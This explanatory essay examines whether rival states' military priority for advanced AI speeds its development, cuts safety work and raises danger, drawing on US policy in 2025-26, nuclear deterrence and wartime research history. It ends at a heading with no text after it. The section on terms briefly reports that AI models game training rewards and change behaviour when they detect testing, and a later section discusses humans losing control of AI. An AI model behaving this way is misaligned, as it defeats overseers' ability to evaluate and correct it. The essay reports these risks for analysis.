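# Military priority for advanced AI and its effect on the speed and safety of development between rival states

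## What does the argument claim, and what has to be true for it to hold?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has become a matter of military rivalry, above all between the United States and China, which lead in the technology and both have nuclear weapons. Some researchers and officials argue that governments that fear each other will treat advanced AI as a top military asset and push hard to develop it. They expect this push to bring advanced AI sooner, leave less time to make it safe, and make the powers more dangerous to each other than they were at the start. Others in the same fields reject parts or most of this argument.

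The argument is easier to test in pieces. It makes five claims, each of which leans on the one before:

1. States see advanced AI as a leading source of military power.
2. Rivalry or war leads them to give it priority over other things they want.
3. That priority makes AI development faster.
4. Developers and armed forces pay for part of the speed with safety work: the research, testing and restraint that keep an AI system reliable, controllable and hard to misuse.
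5. The result makes relations between the rival powers more dangerous.

The argument as a whole can be much less likely to be true than each of its claims. If each of the five claims has a four-in-five chance of being true, provided the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is about one in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). But a later claim can still be true when an earlier one is false. An army could skip tests to get AI into service quickly even if no new model arrived sooner, and a government that wrongly believed its rival was about to pull ahead might still start a war.

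### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build most of them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people, though definitions vary. The research organisation RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The editors let each contributor define AGI, and most had in mind a system that performs a wide range of valuable tasks at or beyond human level with some autonomy. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which AGI must match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.

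Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, which nobody has yet built. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it could be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. On 29 September 2026, however, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that for now the two terms have the same legal meaning. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition, which only Congress could write into statute. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, warned of the confusion this could cause. A US agency that reports spending on "SI" may be referring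 to ordinary AI software, such as a program that sorts invoices. The spelling helps a little to distinguish the two meanings, since officials write two words and researchers usually write one.

An AI system is aligned, roughly, if it acts as its users or designers intend. This is hard to achieve because developers train models partly by rewarding behaviour that stands in for what they want, and capable models often find ways to get the reward without doing what was intended. Rendall and colleagues add that frontier models can frequently detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour, which makes a good test result less reassuring. Even an aligned system can do harm, since it would help an aggressive government pursue its aims.

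Two further terms, security dilemma and arms race, come from the study of international relations. A security dilemma exists when steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and prompt it to respond. AI is prone to this because the same model can have both civilian and military uses, and because outsiders cannot count models the way they count missiles. In an arms race, rivals enlarge or improve their forces in response to each other, and this can continue for decades without a winner. A technology race differs in having a definite end point that each rival tries to reach first.

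Whether AI has such a line is itself in dispute. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that nobody speaks of a race for gross domestic product. For AI, they put the line at a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one state dominate all others. Without that prize, a country that came second could catch up, and losing would be much less frightening. A state "races", on their definition, when the wish to reach AGI before others drives most of what it does about frontier AI. It then avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow everyone else's. They find four assumptions behind the advice to race:

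- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it, while competitors do not, gains a decisive strategic advantage.
- The nation's security depends on who that is.
- Somebody else is racing already or probably will.

The five-claim argument requires weaker assumptions. A general who expects AI only to speed up planning and improve targeting could still give it priority over ships, and that could still lead a government to rush AI development.

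### Two kinds of speed

People who write about an AI race often conflate frontier development with military adoption. Frontier development makes the most capable models more capable, while military adoption happens when armed forces and intelligence services deploy existing models.

A military can adopt AI quickly without speeding up its development. Suppose a company releases a model in March, and by the end of April a defence ministry has bought access, cleared the model for its secure networks, and put several thousand staff officers to work drafting plans with it. That is very fast for a ministry, and the Pentagon set itself a target of this sort in a memorandum of January 2026. But the company's next model arrives no sooner, because its date depends on the company's researchers and its compute (the computing power it uses to train and run AI), and the ministry has added to neither. Adoption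 starts to affect development only when the contract is big enough to change what the company invests, or when the government provides something the company lacks, such as priority for chips or electricity.

The safety risks also differ. A ministry in a hurry is likely to trim test and evaluation, the formal checks a military system passes before and during use. The damage would then come from using a well-known model for a task it was not ready for. A developer in a hurry would instead trim alignment research and pre-release tests, so the damage would come from a model that nobody yet understands.

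### What would count for or against each claim

The claim that states see AI as a leading source of military power is about what leaders believe, so it can be tested against what they write and fund. Strategies that rank AI alongside nuclear forces, with budgets to match, would support it. It would be weaker if armed forces treated AI as ordinary software, or if leaders valued it mainly for the economy. Whether the leaders are right is a separate question. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, regardless of its real state, so a leader who doesn't know or accept Fearon's argument can still act on the fear that AGI would let a rival escape retaliation.

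A government shows its priorities when it divides scarce resources such as money, chips, power stations and engineers. If AI's share grew whenever relations with the rival worsened, that would be good evidence that rivalry was the cause. Selling the rival the technology it needs to develop AI is evidence against this. Rendall and colleagues cite Washington's decision to let the chipmaker Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and infer that the United States has not consistently behaved like a country in a race. The argument also has to rule out commercial demand as the cause of AI development, since companies want better models because customers pay for them. A government that merely lets companies proceed has not given AI military priority.

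The claim that military priority speeds up development holds only if the same models would have appeared later without the state's help. Evidence for it would include extra compute that private investors would not have paid for, or a data centre that opened years early on government land. The claim would fail if private money were so plentiful that public money only replaced it, or if military secrecy kept researchers from learning from each other. The number of soldiers who use AI is almost irrelevant to this claim.

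To show that speed reduces safety, one would want cases in which a developer or a ministry dropped a check because of a rival state. Miles Brundage, who writes in the same collection as Fearon, sees corner-cutting already in the commercial sector, but companies also cut corners to beat commercial competitors, so this alone doesn't show that rivalry between states is the cause. The argument has some theoretical support, including a formal race model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Advocates of racing object that alignment research may need more capable models, both to study and to use as assistants, a point that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out fairly although they oppose racing. If so, slower development would slow safety work too, and a race would reduce safety less than it seems to. Armies also have a selfish reason to keep some checks, since a weapon that fails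 is no use to them.

"More dangerous" is the vaguest phrase in the argument and needs a definition. Signs of danger would include shorter decision times in a crisis, or threats against a rival's AI projects. Sarah Kreps defends nearly the opposite view. She sees the risky period as a long approach to AGI in which each side guesses at the other's abilities, so a faster and more open race might stabilize relations. Evidence that crises grow mainly from bad guesses about a rival would support her view. But her case depends on openness, and it would be much weaker if racing states hid more from each other.

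### From Bostrom to a Manhattan Project for AGI

Much of the idea's vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for "complete world domination". He worried mainly that a machine outside any government's control might gain this advantage.

Ten years later, the focus in Washington had shifted to which government would have superintelligence. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long forecast arguing that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage and that the free world's survival depends on beating China to it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that influential people in US policy circles reportedly read the essay.

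In November of that year the race became a formal proposal, in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress set up the Commission in 2000 to advise it on what trade with China means for national security. The twelve members approved the report unanimously. It contained 32 recommendations, ten of them marked as most important, and the first of the ten asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. The Commission named two specific measures:

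- Congress should give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the money to go with it.
- The secretary of defence should grant a "DX rating" to items that AI developers need. Under US defence procurement rules, suppliers must fill DX orders ahead of all others.

This is priority in a literal sense, and it concerns frontier development. Neither measure covers how soldiers would use the result or safety work. The Commission's definition of AGI is also odd because it begins with systems as good as or better than humans in all cognitive domains but ends with systems that surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". The second standard is close to what researchers call superintelligence.

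The comparison with the Manhattan Project lasted longer than the proposal. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order that called for urgency and ambition comparable to that project (Federal Register, 2025), but for a different purpose, which was to train AI on federal scientific data and speed up research. The Commission had meanwhile changed its first request. According to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, its 2025 list opened with a new agency for export controls and sanctions, while a recommendation on the race in AI and other advanced technologies went into a classified annex.

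### Three risks of racing

In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues responded to calls for a race to superintelligence by warning against one. They accept that superintelligence might let one state dominate the rest, but argue that racing to build it would expose the competing states to three dangers.

A state that races may still be overtaken, since at most one party can win and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States. On this view, it is also not clear that China is trying to win. In public, at least, Beijing neither talks nor acts as if it wants to reach superintelligence first, and there appears to be less secrecy and less control over technology than in the nuclear arms race. If Americans keep insisting that the race is on, China may feel forced to join it.

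Racing could also lead to war in several ways. Automation leaves less time to decide in a crisis and might extend to nuclear launch. Because AI power is hard to measure, both sides could enter a war expecting to win. A state that saw its rival approaching a decisive lead might also choose preventive war, attacking now because the rival will be stronger later. This last possibility is open to doubt, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over what look like harmless computers. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Taiwan, already a point of conflict, produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

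They see a new danger, that people lose control of AI altogether. Building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so a race would shorten the time for work on alignment and draw people and money away from it. A race would also make joint safety research between the two countries harder. Developers will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious one could decide the outcome for everybody. They do not treat disaster as certain, and they quote Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, which found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none.

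They also concede that AGI might help keep the peace, for instance by monitoring arms-control agreements or correcting leaders' misjudgements. Throughout, they warn about what a race would do if one happened, and they doubt that China, for one, has entered one.

Aschenbrenner starts from some of the same fears but gives the opposite advice. He argues that a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to work on safety and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then to intimidate China or disarm it without intolerable consequences. The US government would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

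## Why would a state rank advanced AI among its top military assets?

A state might rank advanced AI among its top military assets because of what a frontier model might add to hacking, intelligence analysis, battle management, autonomous weapons and weapons research. The evidence is much better for some of these uses than for others. Armed forces also use AI for a lot of ordinary office work, but that wouldn't justify ranking it beside nuclear weapons.

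### What a frontier model could do for an armed force

Large programs contain mistakes, some of which let an outsider take control of the computer. Even skilled attackers need a lot of time to find such a flaw, write code that exploits it, and work through the network to the important machines. A model that can read code and test possible flaws could search thousands of programs at once, and a single flaw in common software can open many networks to attack. *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes two security firms that used AI to find flaws in PHP, the software behind an estimated 70% of the world's websites. Defenders benefit too, since they can repair the flaws they find first.

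Intelligence agencies collect more satellite and drone imagery and intercepted messages than their analysts can look at. The Pentagon already has the Maven Smart System, an AI platform for intelligence and targeting. A frontier model could also read reports in many languages and compare them with the images. The main military benefit would be better targeting. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon suggests that better targeting could help China disable US forces early in an attack on Taiwan, though he adds that Chinese missiles are already a big problem for those forces.

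Battle management means deciding which unit should act against which target, and in what order, while the situation keeps changing. A machine might make these decisions better than a human staff, or only faster. The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that better decisions would bring easy victories. Opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect planner loses some of the time. Germany took an enormous risk when it conquered France in 1940, because French and British generals could have cut off and surrounded the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner. An AI might have found the same plan, but the plan would still have been risky.

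Weisiger takes speed more seriously, accepting that a system acting at superhuman speed might overwhelm local defences with swarms of drones. But militaries would get many of the benefits of speed from AI well short of AGI, and in Ukraine both sides have countered drones with jamming and netting.

The war in Ukraine is also why autonomous weapons get so much attention. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) puts drones' share of Russian casualties at about 70%. That is a strong argument for drones but a weaker one for frontier AI. Human pilots steer many of these drones, and if jamming cuts the radio link, a small program that recognises the target can guide the drone over the last stretch. A frontier model would be more useful for writing the drone's software or coordinating a large swarm.

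Weapons research could matter most in the long run, but it is the hardest use to judge in advance. The article in Foreign Affairs places most of today's security-relevant advances in cybersecurity and predicts later ones in biology, codebreaking, electronic warfare and materials science. It also notes that AI works best where a machine can check the answer, which helps explain why the military uses differ so much. A model writing attack code can test whether the code opens the target computer and try again repeatedly if it fails, but nobody can check a war plan that way.

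### The cyber evidence

Among military uses of AI, researchers can measure progress most directly in cyber operations. The strongest measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested in 2026 how well frontier models could attack networks. Such a test is closer to military work than questions about computer security are, because the model has to combine the separate steps of a break-in. But a good result on a test network doesn't establish how well the model would do against an armed force that monitors its systems, changes them, and keeps the most important ones disconnected.

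Governments' use of the models is also evidence. The US National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks, reportedly relies on Mythos, a model built by the American company Anthropic. If so, even an agency with its own expert hackers finds a commercial frontier model worth using. Defence is also a priority. In June 2026 Trump gave the Committee on National Security Systems 30 days to prioritise the cyber defence of the government's most sensitive networks (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

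Weisiger agrees that cyber is the area where AGI could most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin. But cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society as people once feared, even in Ukraine, where Russia has had every reason to use its full capabilities. An AI could be a much better attacker than any human team and still be far from able to leave an enemy defenceless.

Fearon adds that if both sides can break into each other's military systems, neither can be sure its own will work when needed. When something fails, commanders won't know whether the cause is an enemy attack or an ordinary fault. He thinks this could be a mild force for peace, since it makes any complicated operation riskier to start. But a state that could close every security hole in its own systems while shutting down its rival's communications and targeting would gain a great deal in a conventional war, at least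 for a while. Fearon says he doesn't know whether such a one-sided advantage is realistic.

### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

People who expect a decisive strategic advantage think advanced AI could do something larger, such as undermine rivals' nuclear deterrents. Nuclear deterrence works because a state that suffers a surprise attack can still destroy its attacker's cities. To keep that ability, called a secure second strike, nuclear powers hide weapons in submarines, move missiles around on trucks and put bombers in the air. A state that could take this ability away from its rivals would be safe from their nuclear weapons while keeping its own.

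Advanced AI might help a state prevent a rival's nuclear retaliation in several ways. A system far better at hacking than humans could enter the rival's command network and stop the order to launch. A system that combined satellite images, sonar and radio signals could locate the rival's submarines and mobile missiles accurately enough to destroy them all at the same time. Better missile defence could then stop whatever survived. These methods would work better together, because missile defence that can't stop a thousand warheads might stop the five that remain.

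Fearon replies that none of this is likely, and he tries to show that this holds even for superintelligence. He complains that people can always win the debate if they may assume that a future AI has any ability they like, so he asks what even a superintelligence could not do. It could not break the laws of physics or reliably forecast complicated events when the necessary information is missing. It also could not predict a coin toss that a general makes in a closed room, so a defender who chooses a route or hiding place at random keeps some protection, however intelligent the attacker is.

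In a disarming strike, thousands of uncertain steps must all succeed on the first attempt, and nobody can rehearse it. Suppose that a state has 100 launchers and that the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker would fail to disarm its rival almost two times in three, and a single surviving missile could destroy a city. Defenders can reduce the attacker's chances further with decoys. Fearon cites the analyst Edward Geist, who argues that combining the sensor readings may be beyond any computer, including a quantum computer.

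The outcomes might not be independent, though. A cyberattack is attractive because one flaw could disable every launcher at once. Fearon answers that the effect probably wouldn't last. An attacker who had shut down the command network would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before engineers restored it. Nuclear powers already keep much of this equipment air-gapped (physically separate from outside networks), and they could do so more strictly. For links that must use radio, they could combine strong encryption with random codes that sender and receiver hold on paper.

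Fearon thinks perfect missile defence is even less likely than a perfect first strike. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and a defender has to track each of them among the decoys. Even a perfect shield would stop only missiles. A frightened nuclear state could try to bring in small bombs by the routes smugglers use to get large volumes of drugs into well-guarded countries, or release them from underwater drones near a port. Russia's worries about US missile defence already appear to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross long distances by itself. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, a suggestion Fearon credits to Andrew Lim.

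Fearon's best evidence that military and economic superiority counts for little against a nuclear-armed state is North Korea. The United States has thousands more warheads and a vastly larger economy, yet it has neither invaded North Korea nor forced it to stop building nuclear weapons. Fearon compares a war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. If AGI made one country several times richer, that wealth alone would not let it invade a nuclear power.

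Fearon makes a strong case against a permanent escape from deterrence, but his case is weaker on timing. Air gaps, decoys and new submarines take time to arrange, and a defender that noticed the danger late might be exposed for months or years. Fearon admits that the speed of countermeasures would depend on politics and organisation, but he guesses that few leaders would gamble on an untested strike in the meantime. He makes an exception for an AI that could control the minds of officials, which he considers fanciful. He also thinks the effort to restore deterrence could set off a costly and dangerous arms race.

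Nuclear deterrence also covers only part of what armies do. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and nuclear powers quarrel over places that neither would risk its cities for. Fearon expects AI to help in such conflicts, much as early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Aircraft carriers rank high in American planning even though they don't cancel any country's nuclear deterrent, and AI could rank high for similar reasons. But the AI race would then lack the single enormous prize that makes losing unbearable.

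Fearon thinks governments should worry instead that AI could help small groups build biological or chemical weapons. That risk is also a reason to treat AI as a matter of national security, but it gives the United States and China a common interest.

### Turning a lead into military power

Many researchers describe AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the steam engine. Such technologies eventually change almost everything, but slowly, because organisations have to rebuild themselves around them. When factory owners first replaced steam engines with electric motors, they got only modest gains, and the large gains came after they redesigned their factories.

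Fearon makes a similar argument about armies. Even if an AI produced a brilliant design for a drone swarm, a state would still have to build factories, train crews, write doctrine and settle thousands of small questions on which branches of its armed forces disagree. Extra intelligence wouldn't resolve those disagreements. He suspects that the state that benefits most militarily may be the one that uses AI to make its defence industry far more productive, and he thinks this depends more on the quality of its government than on that of its AI.

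The article in Foreign Affairs proposes how Washington should respond to this difficulty. According to the article, private firms and universities will continue to make most of the discoveries, using commercial models, and the discoveries will spread quickly to everyone, including America's rivals. The United States will therefore have only a short time to use a discovery before its rivals learn of it. To do so, the government needs a "conversion machine", the article's term for the institutional capacity to spot a breakthrough early, judge its worth, and turn it into a working capability before a rival does. On this view, leadership in frontier AI is necessary but doesn't produce military power by itself.

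The military value of a lead in AI depends on how long a rival takes to catch up and how long the state's own forces take to put the technology to use. Suppose that China can match an American model nine months after its release, and that the US Army needs three years to equip and train its units around what the model makes possible. By the time those units are ready, China will have had a matching model for more than two years. If the army needed only six months, it would have a three-month advantage. In this example, the army would gain more by shortening its own delay than by adding a few months to the American lead.

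The delay also differs between uses. A hacking team can exploit a newly found flaw within days, without a new factory or rank structure, so even a short lead in cyber can have military value. But a lead in drone design is worth little until factories have produced the drones and soldiers have practised with them. The slow-change view is therefore less convincing for cyber than for nearly all other uses.

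Rivals can also cut short a weapon's advantage without copying it. Weisiger points out that a weapon that gives one side a clear advantage becomes the other side's first target, and that no such system survives for long on a battlefield with so much firepower. An army that fought with AI would have to keep replacing its machines, and the rate of replacement would limit what the AI could achieve. He concludes that the advantage of being first is smaller than most people assume, and that this should reduce the pressure to hurry, provided leaders agree with him.

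### How high does the United States rank AI in practice?

In autumn 2026 the US government made a series of announcements that seem to put AI near the top of its military priorities, though several changed little except a name.

On 13 November the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Its head, Cameron Stanley, said the Pentagon had "moved beyond experimental prototypes". But the new name followed Trump's order on terminology, and the office kept its programmes, tenders and partnerships. The Marine Corps had already told its personnel that the rules on security, purchasing and responsible use were unchanged.

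The larger changes to this office came before it was renamed, and they included both cuts and new spending. In August 2025 the Pentagon placed it under the under secretary for research and engineering, which an official told MeriTalk would carry AI "from laboratory to battlefield" (*DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*). By then the office had lost many senior leaders and technical staff. It also closed its technology directorate, which had received more than $340 million for the 2024 fiscal year, although an official said the closure would have little effect on the office's work, according to MeriTalk's *DoD CDAO to Cut CTO Directorate in FY2026 Budget*. In July 2026 the Pentagon gave the contractor Accenture Federal Services an $821 million order for work on the office's central data platform, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

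On 4 October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force meant to coordinate federal efforts so that the United States stays ahead in AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, is a member. Clayton gave a reason that fits the argument about rivalry when he told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high," according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. But Trump did not announce any powers for the group, and its first duty is to write a report within 120 days.

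That report's topics are also mostly civilian. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists risks to banks, energy, transport, farming and the water supply, and the question of whether AI companies should have to report security breaches to the government. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the task force lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress. The task force's membership is good evidence that AI has the president's attention and that he sees it partly as a security matter, but it is little evidence of whether AI would be funded ahead of ships or aircraft.

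The plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026, goes further. It would join the 11 combatant commands, the top headquarters that direct US forces in a region or for a special task. The Pentagon last added one in 2019. A four-star officer would lead the new command, with some of the powers normally held by a whole service such as the Army. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November called for the nomination of a commander by 7 January 2027 and a first working version of the command by 1 October 2027.

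The command is still only a plan, however, and accounts differ on whether creating it requires a new law. Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorised by law. But National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days. It adds that the powers over budgets and purchasing that Hegseth described may need new legislation. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with its own budget line and narrower purchasing powers. The officials in charge of the project say that if Congress does nothing, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

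Three months before the speech, and with less notice, Hegseth had transferred authority over the Pentagon's unmanned and autonomous systems to a single manager who reports directly to the deputy defence secretary. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) says the manager took over supervision of several existing bodies, including the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces. The manager can now recommend moving money between programmes. The sums could be very large, because the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group for 2027, up from $226 million, according to The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026).

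This project is the clearest sign of military priority in the autumn's announcements. It mainly concerns cheap drones and how fast the armed forces can buy and adapt them. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes a letter from Owen West and Max Strasiser, who run the project. "The goal is not a particular drone," they wrote, and they want "a system built to adapt at scale". That is close to what someone with the general-purpose view of AI would recommend, since it treats the organisation as the obstacle. West and Strasiser count America's lead in "super intelligence", the government's new name for AI, as one of its two great strengths, alongside its sergeants and other noncommissioned officers. But the project takes that lead as given. A new command would buy and use what AI companies had already built, which is military adoption, and nothing in the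 plans announced so far would speed up the next frontier model.

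## What did earlier wars and arms races do to the speed and safety of new technology?

The Manhattan Project is often cited as proof that a government can speed up the development of a technology. German chemists discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split. The US Army took charge of the American bomb programme in the summer of 1942, tested a bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and destroyed Hiroshima with another three weeks later. The project cost about $2 billion and employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. Only a small share of them did research, while most built and ran the factories that made uranium-235 and plutonium, the fuel for the bombs.

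In September 1942 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, got permission to use the AAA rating, the strongest claim on scarce materials in the war economy. It worked much like the DX rating that the U.S.-China Commission later wanted for AGI. Copper was so short that the Treasury lent the project more than 13,000 tons of silver to wind its magnets. Groves also built factories for several ways of making bomb material, so as not to lose a year finding out which would work. A company would normally have tried the most promising one first to avoid wasting money on factories that failed.

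The atomic bomb would almost certainly have come later without the Second World War, because no company had any reason to build one. This makes it an easy case for the claim that military priority speeds up technology, but a poor guide to how much military priority would speed up a technology that customers already pay for, such as AI.

### Wartime research beyond the bomb

Before 1940 the US government paid for very little research outside agriculture. Then President Roosevelt set up what became the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which hired universities and companies to work on military problems. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) collected all 2,254 of the office's contracts, worth more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the height of the war the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight US patents, more than five times the prewar share.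 The money went into radar, penicillin, jet propulsion, computing and early work on the atomic bomb.

Gross and Sampat studied whether this money changed the course of American invention. They defined a cluster as one technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT and Harvard ran the radar laboratories. For each cluster, they calculated the share of patents filed from 1941 to 1948 that came from research the wartime office funded. They then tracked each cluster's annual patenting from 1930 to 1970, controlling for its usual level and for changes common to all clusters.

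Before 1940, clusters that would later receive a lot of wartime funding were growing no faster than those that would receive little. They pulled ahead during the war, fell back when it ended, and then grew rapidly. Doubling a cluster's wartime share was associated with about 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. In Middlesex County, communications patents rose almost thirtyfold during the war, fell back to their prewar level, and by 1965 were more than ten times that level.

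These figures may overstate the effect on the country as a whole. Researchers may have moved from places without contracts to places with them, so part of the gap could be a loss elsewhere. Gross and Sampat acknowledge that they measure how far the clusters grew apart, not the effect on each one. The office might also have picked technologies that were about to grow quickly anyway. Gross and Sampat answer that it chose projects by whether they would help win the war, which is why it put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets. They also find that after the war, American patenting in the funded technologies rose sharply relative to foreign patenting.

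MIT claimed in 1946 that five years of work had advanced knowledge of radar by 25 years. MIT had a reason to exaggerate, but even half that gain would be a large acceleration. However, the wartime office had a greater shortage of researchers than of money, so it sped up radar partly by taking physicists away from other research.

The best evidence suggests that public research money increases private research spending rather than replacing it. *The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) found that when government funding for research in an industry or firm rises by 10%, private research spending there rises by 5% to 6%. A simple comparison could mislead, because governments may support industries that are already growing. The version published in 2025 describes how the study dealt with this by using predicted changes in defence research, with data on industries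 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on firms in France. The reasoning is that defence budgets rise and fall mainly for military and political reasons, which have little to do with what a chemical company, for example, was about to spend.

It would be a mistake to apply this estimate to AI, because a 10% rise in government research funding can only raise company funding by about 5% where public money is a reasonable size compared with private money. Suppose a government funds $1 billion of research in an industry and companies fund $10 billion. A 10% increase costs the government $100 million and, on this estimate, leads companies to spend about $500 million more. If companies were already spending $500 billion, the same $100 million would have to lead them to spend $25 billion more, which is not credible.

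Moretti and colleagues also found that private research rose in the same industry in other countries. A state that pays to get ahead may therefore speed up its competitors too. However, the study covered OECD countries, which don't include China, and the effect might be weaker between countries that restrict trade in the technology.

### When priority didn't buy progress

Alexander Field thinks the Second World War made American industry less productive, although economists have often credited it with the opposite effect. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023), he estimates that total factor productivity in manufacturing (output relative to all the labour and capital used) fell by 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945, a total drop of nearly a fifth.

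Alexander Field gives his main reason in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025). The war forced sudden, radical changes in what factories made. When a car plant switches to bombers, its workers have to learn their work again, and most of what they learn is useful only for bombers. The country had stopped buying many of these products by the time Japan surrendered. The economist Hugh Rockoff, in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, found the case persuasive and as surprising as Field's finding that productivity had risen during the Great Depression.

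Field's findings are consistent with Gross and Sampat's, because Field measures the efficiency of factories while they count inventions. A country can invent better radar while its car plants struggle to build aircraft. But Field's work suggests that military priority has drawbacks. An AI company that had to move its best engineers onto a secret military version of its model might lose time on the next general one, and what the engineers learned might be of little use afterwards.

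The Pentagon has also tried to hurry AI before. In October 1983 its research agency, DARPA, published a plan called *Strategic Computing* (1983) for machines that could see, understand speech and reason like human experts. DARPA chose three military uses to pull the research along:

- a vehicle that could drive itself
- an assistant for pilots
- a system to help manage battles for an aircraft-carrier group

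DARPA expected to spend about $600 million on its Strategic Computing programme in the first five years. Rivalry with other countries helped win support for the plan. President Reagan was raising military spending against the Soviet Union, and Japan had announced a programme to build "Fifth Generation" computers. According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), many members of Congress found Japan more alarming than the Soviet Union.

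DARPA had spent just over $1 billion on the programme by the time it ended in 1993, but had not created machine intelligence. DARPA cancelled both the vehicle and the pilot's assistant. Researchers had put great hope in expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists, but they could not combine the necessary abilities in one general system. Computer vision also disappointed them. However, speech recognition met or exceeded its goals, and the Navy got two useful planning systems. Software for military transport reportedly contributed enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything DARPA had spent on AI under the plan.

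Roland and Shiman began their history of Strategic Computing under a DARPA contract, which ended early after a new official decided that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and an unfavourable one would help the agency's enemies. They argue that the programme failed because DARPA tried to schedule inventions. Engineers could plan the Apollo spacecraft because its components existed or were within reach. Strategic Computing depended on components that nobody knew how to make, and the system failed when engineers couldn't produce a few of them.

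The Manhattan Project only partly fits this explanation. In 1944, scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, found that plutonium from the new reactors would not work in the simple gun design they had planned. They had about a year to perfect a much harder method, which squeezes the plutonium with explosives, and they succeeded. So a crash programme can sometimes lead to an invention under time pressure.

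Part of the difference was probably how much priority each project actually had. Adjusted for inflation, the Manhattan Project cost more than ten times as much as Strategic Computing, in about a third of the time. When automatic spending cuts hit the budget in the mid-1980s, Reagan protected his missile-defence programme, which left programmes like Strategic Computing to take more of the cuts. A government that talks about beating its rivals in AI may still give AI low priority.

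### Hurry and safety at Los Alamos

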